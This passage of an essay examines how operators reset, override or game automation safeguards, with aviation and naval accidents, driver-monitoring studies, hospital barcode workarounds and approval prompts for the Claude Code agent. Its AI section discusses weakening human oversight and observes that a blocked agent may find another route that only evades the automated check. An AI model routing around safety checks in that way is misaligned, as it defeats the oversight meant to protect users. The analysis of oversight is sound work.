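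The aircraft had banked 54° before the first officer reacted. As he rolled it back towards level, he also pulled back on his stick and kept pulling, and the aircraft climbed at up to 11,000 feet per minute until it stalled. The captain called "pull down", which can mean two opposite things. When the captain pushed his stick forward, it had little effect, because the computers add the two pilots' inputs together. The aircraft hit the sea less than four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

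In normal law, the stall protection would have limited the effect of the first officer's pull. The airline had not trained the pilots to recover an A320 from extreme attitudes. It cited an Airbus manual that said such training was unnecessary for protected aircraft. The reset removed the protections, and the pilots had not practised for the situation that followed.

#### Resets that hide a fault

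The airline's maintenance staff had also come to rely on resets. Their records show 23 occurrences of the limiter problem in 2014. In most cases they reset a computer, ran a test that the system passed, and closed the report. They then treated the next failure as a new one. The troubleshooting manual called for replacing the limiter's electronic module if the problem persisted, but they never reached that step because the system passed the test every time.

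An intermittent fault makes a reset look more effective than it is, because the equipment might have recovered anyway. A reset can still be a good way to continue a flight. On a flight nine days before the accident, the crew dealt with 13 such cautions by pressing the buttons, and nothing bad happened. But somebody has to count the resets, and the airline's system did not count those that pilots failed to report.

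### USS John S. McCain: a simpler mode with fewer safeguards

In 2016 the US Navy fitted the John S. McCain with a touch-screen steering system, which the ship's captain, Alfredo Sanchez, soon had reason to distrust. Miller, Rose and colleagues, reporting for ProPublica, count 63 alerts in August 2017 alone, most of them about steering and most quickly fixed. The ship had no technician with specialised training in the system, and the second in command told investigators that the technicians usually dealt with a fault by rebooting.

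At about 4:35 a.m. on August 21, as the ship approached the Singapore Strait, the system gave another false alarm. Sanchez, who often preferred backup manual mode, ordered the helmsman to switch to it. According to Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a digest of the official reports, Sanchez believed this mode gave a more direct connection to the steering. Captains of similar ships had told him they liked it too, although the Navy's written guidance listed a computer-assisted mode as the normal one.

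In the computer-assisted mode, steering moves from one station to another only if a sailor at each station presses a button. In backup manual mode, any station can take the steering alone. The designers allowed this because a station elsewhere on the ship might need to take over if an attack destroyed the bridge. But Sanchez's bridge was intact, and he did not intend to give up the need for confirmation at the second station. The danger of using manual mode was not clear to him, or even to the Navy.

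About 45 minutes after the change of mode, he saw that an inexperienced helmsman was struggling to manage speed as well as steering. He ordered the crew to move the speed controls to the neighbouring station, the lee helm. The steering moved there too, but investigators never established who had transferred it, and everyone involved denied doing so. When the helmsman turned his wheel, the ship did not respond. A small box of text on the screen showed which station had control, but neither sailor noticed it, and the helmsman reported a loss of steering.

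The crew were still transferring the speed controls, one propeller shaft at a time, and in the process the two shafts stopped working together. When an officer ordered the ship to slow down, only the left shaft slowed, and the ship swung to the left. The captain saw that the rudders were straight and could not tell why the ship was turning. Just over three minutes after the helmsman's report, the ship collided with the tanker Alnic MC. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* reports that 10 people died and 48 were injured.

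The steering had worked throughout. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures, and that the use of backup manual mode contributed. The mismatched propellers would have been dangerous in any mode, but only backup manual mode let one sailor transfer steering control by accident.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302: off, and on again

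On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people on board. Almost immediately, the left angle-of-attack sensor began giving readings that were far too high, and a stall warning shook the captain's control column. Once the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS began using the tailplane to push the nose down, as it had on a Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018.

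The crew apparently recognised what was happening. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing had told pilots to cut power to the tailplane's motor with two switches and leave it off for the rest of the flight. The first officer called for the switches, and the crew used them, which stopped MCAS. The flight recorder shows one more nose-down command, after which the tailplane did not move.

The switches also disabled the buttons that let the pilots move the tailplane electrically. The tailplane was still set too far nose-down, and they now had only a hand-turned wheel to correct it. The engines were still close to take-off thrust and the aircraft was accelerating, which increased the air's force on the tail and made the wheel harder to turn. The first officer tried it and said it wasn't working.

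About two and a half minutes after the crew cut the power, the tailplane moved electrically again, so they must have restored the power. They made two very short nose-up corrections. A few seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing everyone on board.

Boeing's bulletin said that pilots could use the electric trim buttons to relieve the force on the column before they cut the power. The order of these steps mattered, as it did with the AirAsia breakers, but Boeing gave it only in a note. The American investigators later argued that better handling of the trim and thrust would have saved the flight. They may be right, but the crew had only a few minutes to work this out, while a false stall warning shook the column.

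On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft's pilots met the same kind of fault and cut power to the motor that moves the tailplane. When they restored power, the problem returned, so they cut it again and adjusted the tailplane by hand for the rest of the flight. That crew survived switching the motor back on, but doing so was fatal on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 because the aircraft was low, very fast and already badly out of trim.

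### Comparing the four decisions

| | Did they know the side effects? | How much time did they have? | Did a procedure allow it? | Could they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lufthansa 1829 | Mostly; technicians warned them about alternate law | 55 minutes, nearly all in level flight | No procedure existed; technicians advised it | Probably; they had already switched another unit off and on |
| AirAsia 8501 | Apparently not | Plenty; they acted in under a minute | Not among the approved resets, but the rule was ambiguous | Only with a further step that nobody took |
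| John S. McCain | No | 45 minutes before the handover, three minutes after it | The mode was available but was not the normal one | Yes, with one button that nobody pressed |
| Ethiopian 302 | Partly | A few minutes, close to the ground | Cutting the power, yes; restoring it, no | Yes, but MCAS came back too |

The clearest difference between the Lufthansa flight and the others is that the Lufthansa pilots knew about the side effects. Lufthansa's pilots and AirAsia's both ended up in alternate law in closely related aircraft. The Lufthansa pilots expected it and were flying level when it happened. The AirAsia pilots probably did not expect it, because the first officer would hardly have waited nine seconds if he had known that the autopilot was about to disconnect. KNKT similarly considers the time between the fourth caution and the loss of power too short for the pilots to have discussed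 the plan and its consequences.

The AirAsia crew had no need to hurry, because they could have left the limiter alone and flown to Singapore. But repeated alarms encourage people to act quickly just to stop them. AINonline's *Faulty Rudder Control, Pilots' Response Led to AirAsia Crash* (2015) reports that the investigators asked Airbus to give pilots a way to manage repeated cautions. The A320 already had a button that could silence this caution, but the instructions said to use it only for false alarms.

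Here too, official approval did not predict whether an action would work. The Lufthansa remedy worked even though it was in no handbook, while the Ethiopian crew began with the approved action and still lost the aircraft.

Whether people can undo an action also depends on what has happened since. A pilot can push a breaker back in, but this does not level an aircraft banking at 54°. The safest time to experiment is when the aircraft or ship is stable and would remain so if the experiment failed. Only the Lufthansa crew were clearly in that position.

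Four cases are too few to establish how often each factor matters. They are also unusual, because investigators rarely write a long report about a component that somebody switched off without trouble. We therefore can't tell from them whether switching components off is usually wise.

### How a workaround becomes a procedure

Airbus turned the Lufthansa crew's improvisation into an official procedure in 33 days. On December 8, 2014, it sent every operator of the A320 family a bulletin warning that if two or three vanes jam at the same angle, an increase in Mach number can activate the stall protection, which pushes the nose down, possibly so strongly that pulling the stick fully back will not stop it. The remedy was to switch off two of the three air data units. The next day, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the procedure mandatory and required airlines to inform crews before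 their next flight. Airbus and EASA issued similar instructions for the larger A330 and A340.

The official procedure calls for switching off two units, although the crew had switched off only one. One was enough for them because the computers had already rejected another. If the computers had still accepted all three, switching off one would have left two. With the official procedure, the next crew doesn't need to know whether the computers have already rejected a unit, which they might not be able to see.

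The procedure also meant that the next crew wouldn't have to search for a remedy. Lufthansa's pilots had needed almost an hour and help from the ground to find one, and they had time to do so because they had managed to stop the descent. Pilots who can't stop it need to know the remedy already. Airbus described the procedure as provisional and said it was working on a permanent solution.

The US Navy's steering system had a less useful kind of official workaround. According to Miller and colleagues, officials discovered in 2014 that one component malfunctioned if it tracked more than 150 ships. They told sailors to delete some before the total got that high, and to disconnect the feed from a worldwide ship-tracking service if it sent the system too much data. These instructions kept the equipment running but showed crews less of the traffic around them, probably when it was heaviest. Airbus's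 procedure also has a drawback, but only after a rare failure and for the rest of one flight.

An official rule can also require knowledge that nobody has provided. The A320 handbook listed the computers that pilots could reset in flight, and required them to "fully understand the consequences" before touching any other. KNKT found this ambiguous. The captain of flight 8501 might have thought he understood the consequences because he had watched the reset on the ground, but Airbus's documents did not describe what it would do in the air. Business Insurance quotes an Indonesian investigator asking for a procedure "to prevent the pilots from improvising". No manual can cover every fault, so pilots will still sometimes improvise. A manual could at least list what each breaker turns off, which would have helped this crew more than a general warning.

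### Should there always be an off switch?

The case for letting pilots override limits also supports an unconditional off switch, since the person in charge needs a sure way to stop automation that has gone wrong. An off switch would have helped the Lufthansa crew, who held the stick back for nearly an hour while people on the ground worked out how to disable a function by cutting off its data. The NTSB describes a similar problem on a fishing boat, whose captain could not disengage the autopilot as he entered a harbour. He thought he had repaired it, but two days later it failed again while he was away from the wheel, and the boat turned sharply and ran aground.

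The opposing argument is that people tend to switch automation off when they are confused, which is when they most need its protection. The AirAsia first officer pulled back for most of the last four minutes, and working stall protection would have kept his mistake from stalling the aircraft. The NTSB's *Heeling Accident on M/V Crown Princess* (2008) describes a similar mistake by a cruise ship officer, who thought the ship was turning too fast, disengaged the automatic steering and took the wheel himself. His steering made the ship lean by about 24°, and 298 people were injured.

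These arguments conflict less if the switch turns off only the faulty function. Earlier 737s had one switch that cut off the autopilot's control of the tailplane and another that cut off the pilots' electric control as well. On the 737 MAX, either switch cut off both. With a switch for MCAS alone, the Ethiopian crew could have stopped the software and still used their buttons to move the tailplane back. The Lufthansa crew would have benefited from a switch for the stall protection alone, although a confused crew could misuse that too.

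A selective switch needs a clear display of which functions have been lost, and pilots need to have practised flying without them. The switch should probably be slightly awkward to use when nothing is wrong. That awkwardness is acceptable where people have a minute to think, but not where an aircraft is diving, so the switch should be within easy reach for functions that can push the nose down strongly.

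An emergency switch doesn't help if operators misunderstand what it does or which mode the system is in. The John S. McCain had an emergency button that would have given steering back to the helmsman. PassageMaker reproduces the NTSB's finding that pressing it would probably have prevented the collision. Pressing it was also the first step in the ship's procedure for a loss of steering. The helmsman did not press it because he thought it would send steering to a compartment at the stern. The officer in charge told him to skip that step because she thought the ship was still in backup manual mode, but by then it was not.

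## Working around attention checks and approval prompts

The helmsman of the John S. McCain had a button for taking the steering back from another station. Other safeguards check the operator. A car that steers itself along a highway sounds an alarm if the driver seems inattentive, and a hospital computer shows a warning if a nurse gives a drug without scanning it. No sensor can detect attention or judgement directly, so these safeguards check for an action that usually goes with them. People can learn to perform that action without paying attention or using judgement, often with no intent to deceive.

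### What the safeguard measures

| Safeguard | What it registers | What it should establish | How the two can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering sensor | A small turning force on the wheel | The driver is ready to take over | The driver nudges the wheel while eating |
| Cabin camera | The direction of the eyes or head | The driver is watching the traffic | The driver faces forward with her mind elsewhere |
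| Barcode scanner | Codes that match the order | The right patient is getting the right drug | The code scanned is not on the patient |
| Approval prompt | A click or a key press | A person has judged the action | The person clicks without reading |

In an ordinary car, steering force is a by-product of driving. When a car requires it at intervals, drivers apply it to meet the requirement, so it becomes weaker evidence of attention. Economists call a similar effect Goodhart's law, where a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. Logs had the same problem in the plants Bainbridge described, because operators could fill them in without noticing the numbers.

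Attention checks and approval prompts are of some use. A driver who responds to a message within three seconds is presumably awake, and a click shows that somebody is at the keyboard. But when a car may need its driver to brake at once, it isn't enough to establish that the driver is awake.

A safeguard can also give a warning to someone who is already paying attention. These false alarms make it more likely to miss people who aren't, because a driver who gets a warning while holding the wheel and watching the road learns that clearing it only takes a nudge of the wheel.

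### A month with Tesla's Autopilot

Partial automation steers a car within its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how drivers adapt to the safeguards in these systems. They trained 14 people, 12 of them men, for about an hour and a half, then gave each a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. None of the participants had used partial automation before.

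Tesla's Autopilot used the force on the steering wheel to infer whether the driver's hands were on it. The car had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it to monitor attention. When the sensor registered too little force, a message and a flashing blue light appeared on the central screen. If the driver did nothing, tones followed. If the driver still did not respond, the car slowed down and the driver could not use Autopilot again for the rest of the trip.

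The drivers received 3,858 alerts in 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, about one every three miles. They ended 98% of these alerts at the first, silent stage. Their behaviour changed over the month.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers together | 9 | 1 |

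Drivers became less attentive around the first-stage alerts, even though the fall in escalations suggests that the safeguard taught them to respond before alerts escalated. Between the first week and the fourth, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Glances away from both the road and the screen and time spent on activities unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. Drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put one back in both weeks, but in week 4 they let go again about a second sooner after the alert ended.

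Mueller and colleagues conclude that the drivers had learned the timing of the alerts and found "windows of opportunity" for other activities. In an invented example, a driver ignores the road twice in an hour for 40 seconds each time, and both alerts escalate. A month later, she ignores it ten times in an hour for 12 seconds each time, and no alerts escalate. The car records fewer escalated alerts, but her total inattention has risen from 80 seconds to 120. It is hard to say whether she is safer, because a long lapse is more dangerous than a short one, but enough short lapses leave little supervision between them.

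The sensor was also poor at recognising drivers who were complying. Drivers had at least one hand on the wheel at the start of 52% of the first-stage alerts and of eight of the nine lockouts for which the video showed their hands. The alerts also distracted drivers, because the message was on the central screen. Drivers looked towards the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage alert and 56% of the time during it.

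The researchers analysed video only from the alerts and the ten seconds before and after them, so they could not measure how attention changed over whole trips. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the decline in lockouts mostly reflects that driver's behaviour. The participants were also getting used to an unfamiliar car, and a month may be too short to show how an owner would eventually drive it.

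### Hands on the wheel, eyes elsewhere

A companion study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), compared driving with and without automation, which the Tesla study did not do. Between 2016 and 2019, 29 people in the Boston area each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Like the Tesla system, Volvo's Pilot Assist steered, controlled speed and relied on a steering sensor. Analysts reviewed video of highway driving and noted when drivers did something that needed their hands and usually their eyes, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

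Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update, group B after an update that kept the automatic steering on more continuously, and group C after another that made the warnings more insistent. The table gives the share of driving time each group spent on these tasks.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
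|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving by hand, perhaps because they did not trust it yet. Their distraction with Pilot Assist then more than tripled. IIHS's own summary, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), oversimplifies this by reporting that all three groups did distracting things more often with Pilot Assist than without it.

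Some of these percentages come from very little driving. Group B's ten drivers together used Pilot Assist on highways for only about 36 minutes in the last two weeks, and group A's for about an hour. Group C used it for 26 hours, so its figures are more reliable. But the researchers had recruited group C for its highway driving, and its training emphasised the system's benefits. Reagan said he couldn't be sure that the software explained the differences. Even with more insistent warnings, group C was distracted for about a third of its time using Pilot Assist.

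The Volvo study also shows how little a steering sensor can reveal about a driver's attention. Group B's drivers kept contact with the wheel practically all the time with Pilot Assist on, yet in the last two weeks they spent a quarter of that time on other tasks. Group C's drivers had both hands off the wheel for at most 2% of the time. Nearly all this driving would have passed even a perfect check for hands on the wheel.

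*Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving*, a survey, found that most regular users considered the safeguards helpful and felt safer with them, though some found them annoying and tried to get around them. Yet 53% of those who used General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% of those who used Autopilot, and 12% of those who used Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were comfortable treating the car as self-driving. A driver who believes the car can drive itself has no reason to watch the road between alerts, even if she responds to every one.

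### What a camera misses

A camera that tracks the driver's gaze should catch someone who holds the wheel while looking at a phone. It also lets a manufacturer offer hands-free driving, as Ford does with BlueCruise. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise on hit stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or swerved.

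NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that BlueCruise restarted its distraction timer whenever the driver glanced briefly at the road. Such a timer limits how long each look away can last, but not the total time spent looking away. Before his car hit a stopped vehicle in San Antonio, Texas, one driver had looked away repeatedly and back at the road only minimally. He was searching for a charging station, according to WDBO's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* reports that he received two alerts about 30 seconds before the crash, so the monitor detected some of his distraction but didn't get him to keep looking at the road. Moments before the crash, the driver of a car ahead had changed lanes just in time to avoid the stopped vehicle.

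In Philadelphia, the investigators found a different gap: the monitor could not tell whether the driver was watching the road or an object in her line of sight, so she could have used her phone without setting off an alert. She was also impaired by alcohol, which the NTSB listed first in its statement of probable cause. She was driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. Better gaze tracking might have caught phone use, but it could still have missed her impairment, because a drunk driver can look straight ahead.

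Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, CNN). This is consistent with the NTSB's complaint that the monitor's design was too permissive. The NTSB wants monitors to evaluate a driver's glances over a longer period, and it wants federal performance standards. The United States has no such standards, although IIHS and Europe's new-car assessment programme already run stricter tests. Federal rules also do not require cars to record how partial automation was operating before a crash. Without such records, nobody can reliably compare crash rates under different kinds of monitoring.

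In 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles to strengthen Autopilot's attention checks. But Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a congressman's September 2026 letter about 43 videos, 17 of them from that year, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. He asked whether the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera obstructed. The videos suggest that the recall did not end the problem, though videos that people chose to post cannot show how common it is, or whether the monitor failed or somebody defeated it.

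NHTSA has two open investigations into Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, which also requires an attentive driver. One began in October 2025, after more than 50 reports of traffic-law violations and a series of crashes. The other, which NHTSA escalated in March 2026, covers 3.2 million vehicles and concerns whether the system fails to detect poor visibility or warn the driver of it. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that the regulator found crashes in which the warning did not come in time. A late warning matters more if drivers have learned to rely on the car's prompts to know when to look up.

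Using the controls doesn't prove good judgement either. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, a Tesla driver who hit a house in Texas and killed a woman had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. A check that measured only input would have counted that driver as fully engaged.

### Why nurses work around barcode checks

Drivers who answer messages on the highway could usually have waited, but nurses who bypass a barcode check often do so because faulty or unsuitable equipment keeps them from giving a patient medicine on time.

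In many hospitals, a nurse scans a code on the patient's wristband and another on the drug before giving it. The computer compares them with the prescription to help confirm that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are correct. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, examined how this worked at five hospitals. They shadowed nurses at two of them, interviewed staff and managers at all five, attended meetings about the systems, took part in one hospital's analysis of how the process could fail, and studied logs of overridden alerts.

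They found 15 types of workaround, which fall into three groups.

- Leaving out a step, such as scanning the wristband or reading an alert.
- Doing the steps in a different order, for example recording a drug as given before the patient has taken it.
- Adding a step that nobody authorised, such as scanning a copy of the patient's code kept somewhere other than on the patient.

The last kind can leave a record that shows no error. If a nurse scans a copy of one patient's code and then walks to the wrong bed, the computer still finds a match because it compared the prescription with the copy. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a similar case from when one hospital introduced its system. The label on a drug was smudged, so the nurse scanned a label from the prescribing software instead, and the system compared the order with itself.

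#### Causes in the work and the equipment

Koppel and colleagues also identified 31 causes of these workarounds. Wristbands were missing, soaked or chewed. Drug labels were torn, smudged or covered by other labels, and some drugs had no barcode at all. Scanners failed, batteries ran down and the wireless connection dropped. Emergencies left no time for scanning. Sometimes scanning a patient's wristband before giving a drug through a drip would have meant waking him.

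A conscientious nurse is under as much pressure from these causes as a careless one, and perhaps more. If a patient is in pain and his wristband won't scan, the rules require her to get a new wristband while he waits. If she instead checks his name and date of birth herself and gives him the drug, she breaks the procedure but may still achieve its purpose. This becomes a problem when she bypasses the scan again on a busier night and skips her own check too.

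The list of 31 causes shows that work can clash with the check in many ways, but not what share of bypasses came from broken equipment and what share from habit or haste. A nurse may also start a workaround during a week of failing scanners and keep using it after the hospital replaces them. Still, disciplining nurses alone will not fix equipment problems such as flat scanner batteries. Koppel and colleagues recommend making it easier to follow the policy than to depart from it.

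Later evidence suggests that many hospitals have not managed this. A 2021 observational study by Mulac and colleagues, cited by Patient Safety Solutions, found that problems with barcode checks were still widespread. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, describes a study of high-risk drugs that found pharmacists used workarounds too.

#### What an override rate measures

The logs recorded alert overrides for 4.2% of the patients and 10.3% of the medications that nurses charted. These figures do not measure how often nurses worked around the system. An override appears in the log, and a skipped wristband scan may too, but scanning a duplicate code looks like compliance. A hospital that pressured nurses to override less could therefore lower its override rate by driving them to workarounds that are harder to detect.

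Some overrides are correct, because most alerts can be false even when the check is accurate. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 doses are wrong, and that the system raises an alert for 9 of those 10 and for 5% of the correct doses, perhaps because of a bad label or a late entry in the records. That makes about 500 false alerts, so fewer than 2 alerts in 100 concern a real error. A nurse who overrides every alert will be right more than 98% of the time and will see no sign of a problem in an ordinary week, but she will also let through all nine errors that the system caught.

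Telling her to be more careful wouldn't change those numbers much. Cutting the false alerts to 0.5% of correct doses would leave about 50, so roughly one alert in seven would be real. That might make the alerts worth her time.

### Approving the actions of an AI agent

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and edits programs, runs commands on the user's computer and reads the results. A mistaken command could delete files or expose private data, so the software can ask for approval before each action. If nearly all the actions are harmless, the user learns that "yes" is nearly always the right answer.

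Users can also face a large number of prompts. Another Anthropic study, covering about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, found that average use of Claude Code was 20 hours per week. If a prompt appeared every two minutes, that would be 600 prompts a week, and few people would read the later ones as carefully as the first.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's models through its developer interface. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, new users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with about 5% for new users.

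#### Lost oversight or selective intervention

Anthropic interprets the rise in automatic approval as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop checking every step and intervene when something looks wrong. Interruptions nearly doubled, which favours this reading. They should have fallen or stayed level if users had simply stopped supervising as they got comfortable, like the Volvo drivers whose distraction grew in the second half of the month.

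But the increase may be largely due to the change of settings. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, and so has less need to interrupt. Suppose a new user refuses 6 actions in 100 steps and interrupts 5 times, making 11 corrections. An experienced user who has turned off the prompts interrupts 9 times and refuses nothing. Interruptions have gone up, but corrections have fallen from 11 to 9. If the new user had refused only 2 actions, corrections would have risen from 7 to 9. To tell these cases apart, one would need to count refusals as well as interruptions, and know how many bad actions there were to catch.

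Users may also interrupt for reasons other than stopping a dangerous action, such as remembering another requirement or changing their minds about the design. People with 750 sessions are not a random sample of those who started. Those who had a bad experience early on may have given up, leaving the people whose work suits the agent and who therefore have good reason to trust it.

Anthropic points out that Claude Code required manual approval of each action by default, so part of the shift may come from people adjusting the product to their preferences as they learn about it. Choosing a setting is different from losing concentration, and a programmer who works on disposable copies of her files may sensibly turn the prompts off. The company also suggests that people allow its models less freedom than the models can handle. It bases this partly on estimates by METR, an organisation that tests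 AI systems, of how difficult a task a model can complete. But a model that can finish a difficult task may still do damage along the way.

The data come from Anthropic, which sells the agent, and The Decoder repeats Anthropic's figures, so its article is not independent confirmation. Outsiders would learn more from an experiment that planted harmful actions among ordinary ones and compared how many of the harmful actions people caught when they approved every step with how many they caught when they watched and interrupted. The result would probably depend on the action. A person can notice a badly edited file an hour later and restore it, but interrupting the agent doesn't help after it has sent a confidential document to the wrong address.

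This suggests asking for approval only when an action is hard to undo. A user who sees five prompts a day can read them. Somebody still has to decide which actions those are, and if they wrongly leave one out, she gets no prompt for an action she needed to review. Intervening only when necessary also requires her to see what the agent is doing and understand it in time. If she leaves it running while she goes to lunch, she is delegating the work rather than supervising it, which may be reasonable.

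#### When software does the approving

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that most of its paying users would no longer get an approval prompt for each action by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent tries another route. Anthropic says the check caught more dangerous commands in its tests than manual review did.

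If that is right, manual approval performed poorly, which supports the suspicion that many approval clicks involved little review. But the company was testing its own product, and the comparison depends on which commands the reviewers saw and how attentive they were, since tired reviewers are easier to outperform.

Automated checking avoids boredom, but it can still measure the wrong thing, because it detects features that usually accompany dangerous commands. When a check blocks one route and the agent finds another, the new route may be safer, or it may merely lack those features. The drivers in the Tesla study adapted to their safeguard in a similar way, but an agent can try many more routes in an hour than a driver can.

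The new default also changes the meaning of future usage figures. When manual approval was the default, users had to choose to run the agent without it, so the rising share who did showed at least that people wanted fewer prompts. Now that automatic checking is the default, that share will include everyone who never opened the settings.

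## Whether operators can still take over

A driver who watches the road, or a programmer who reads every prompt, can still fail to take over when the automation goes wrong. They have to notice the problem, work out what it is and respond in time. Long use of automation could weaken any of these abilities. Most of the evidence comes from airline pilots, and it suggests that some abilities fade much faster than others.

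### Noticing, diagnosing and acting in time

If a takeover succeeds only when the operator does all three things, its probability is:

P(success) = P(notice) × P(diagnose, given notice) × P(act in time, given both)

In a hypothetical example, an operator notices 90% of failures, correctly diagnoses 80% of those she notices, and acts in time on 70% of those she diagnoses. She rescues only about half of the situations (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4%), although none of the three rates looks alarming. A ten-point improvement helps most at the weakest step. Acting in time on 80% would raise her success rate to 57.6%, while noticing every failure would raise it only to 56%.

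The formula leaves out several things. People don't always diagnose before they act. The crew of Lufthansa 1829 stopped their descent long before anyone suspected frozen vanes. The steps also compete for time, so training pilots to diagnose more carefully could leave them less time to respond. And the formula covers only cases where somebody ought to take over, so it omits the harm done by people who take over from automation that was working, as the officer on the Crown Princess did.

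Pilots in the same cockpit read the same displays and trust the same automation, so they tend to miss the same things. If two pilots each noticed 90% of failures independently, at least one of them would notice 99%, but when their misses overlap, the combined figure is lower. On the approach of Asiana 214, all three pilots watching missed the autothrottle's change to HOLD mode.

### Three broken instruments

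In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues came close to measuring the three steps separately. They tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a NASA simulator. They secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then caused three failures. The pilot's altimeter lagged, his heading indicator gave a false direction, and finally a blockage made every airspeed display in the cockpit wrong. Another 747 pilot sat in the second seat and did whatever the subject asked, but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

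| Failure | Noticed | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed | Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| All airspeed displays | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Almost everyone noticed that something was wrong, but fewer diagnosed the fault, and many who did still failed to prevent the consequences. Thirteen pilots worked out that the altimeter was faulty and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude, so at least nine did both. If success means holding the altitude, at most four of the 13 succeeded, and the formula gives at most 1.0 × 0.81 × 0.31, or about 0.25. All five pilots who never looked at another altimeter left their altitude.

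In the heading failure, ten pilots stayed on their heading but only nine diagnosed the fault. At least one pilot therefore succeeded without knowing what was wrong, which the formula rules out.

The airspeed failure was the most dangerous. Fifteen pilots followed the false reading until the control column shook to warn of a stall. Fourteen of the 16 lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots had the problem under control after at most two warnings, while the others got between four and 13.

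A real crew would probably do better than the pilots in the simulator, because a real second pilot speaks up and the warning system usually works. A stall warning also leaves time to recover. But pilots in a simulator tend to expect trouble, while a pilot on an ordinary night flight may have seen nothing go wrong for months. The nearly perfect noticing in the simulator may therefore overstate how often pilots notice problems on real flights.

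### Skills of the hand and skills of the head

The same 16 pilots also flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches, in which the crew abandons a landing and climbs away. They flew on autopilot, by hand with a flight director (a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot how to steer), or by hand using only the basic instruments ("raw data"). Only two said they ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, but the group mostly flew well. During the arrival, they missed 5 of 48 altitude assignments in each hand-flown condition and 1 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant.

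The pilots had more trouble with speed. On the arrival, they missed 11 of 48 speed assignments when they flew by hand with the flight director and autothrottle on, and 7 of 48 when they flew by raw data. Casner and colleagues suspect a problem with the autothrottle, or with pilots' understanding of it, when the autopilot is off. The pilots of Asiana 214 were using the autothrottle with the autopilot off when they lost track of their speed.

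The pilots did worse at navigation. The researchers asked them to navigate by radio beacon without the flight management computer, a skill all of them had learned in training and none still practised. Nearly all could tune a beacon and fly to it, so they remembered how the equipment worked. But four pilots failed to begin descents to altitudes they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misjudged where to abandon the approach, three went below the minimum height, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards. Only one of the 16 finished without any such error.

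The pilots had mainly lost the habit of keeping track of where the aircraft was and what came next, which the computer normally does for them. This fits an experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, published in 1971, in which people learned to fly on instruments and then stopped for four months. Afterward, they remembered how to handle the controls much better than they remembered procedures.

#### Where the mind goes

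About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time on autopilot, about 12% when flying by hand with the flight director, and 7% when flying by raw data. However, the pilots knew that researchers were watching them. Drivers using partial automation show a similar drift in attention.

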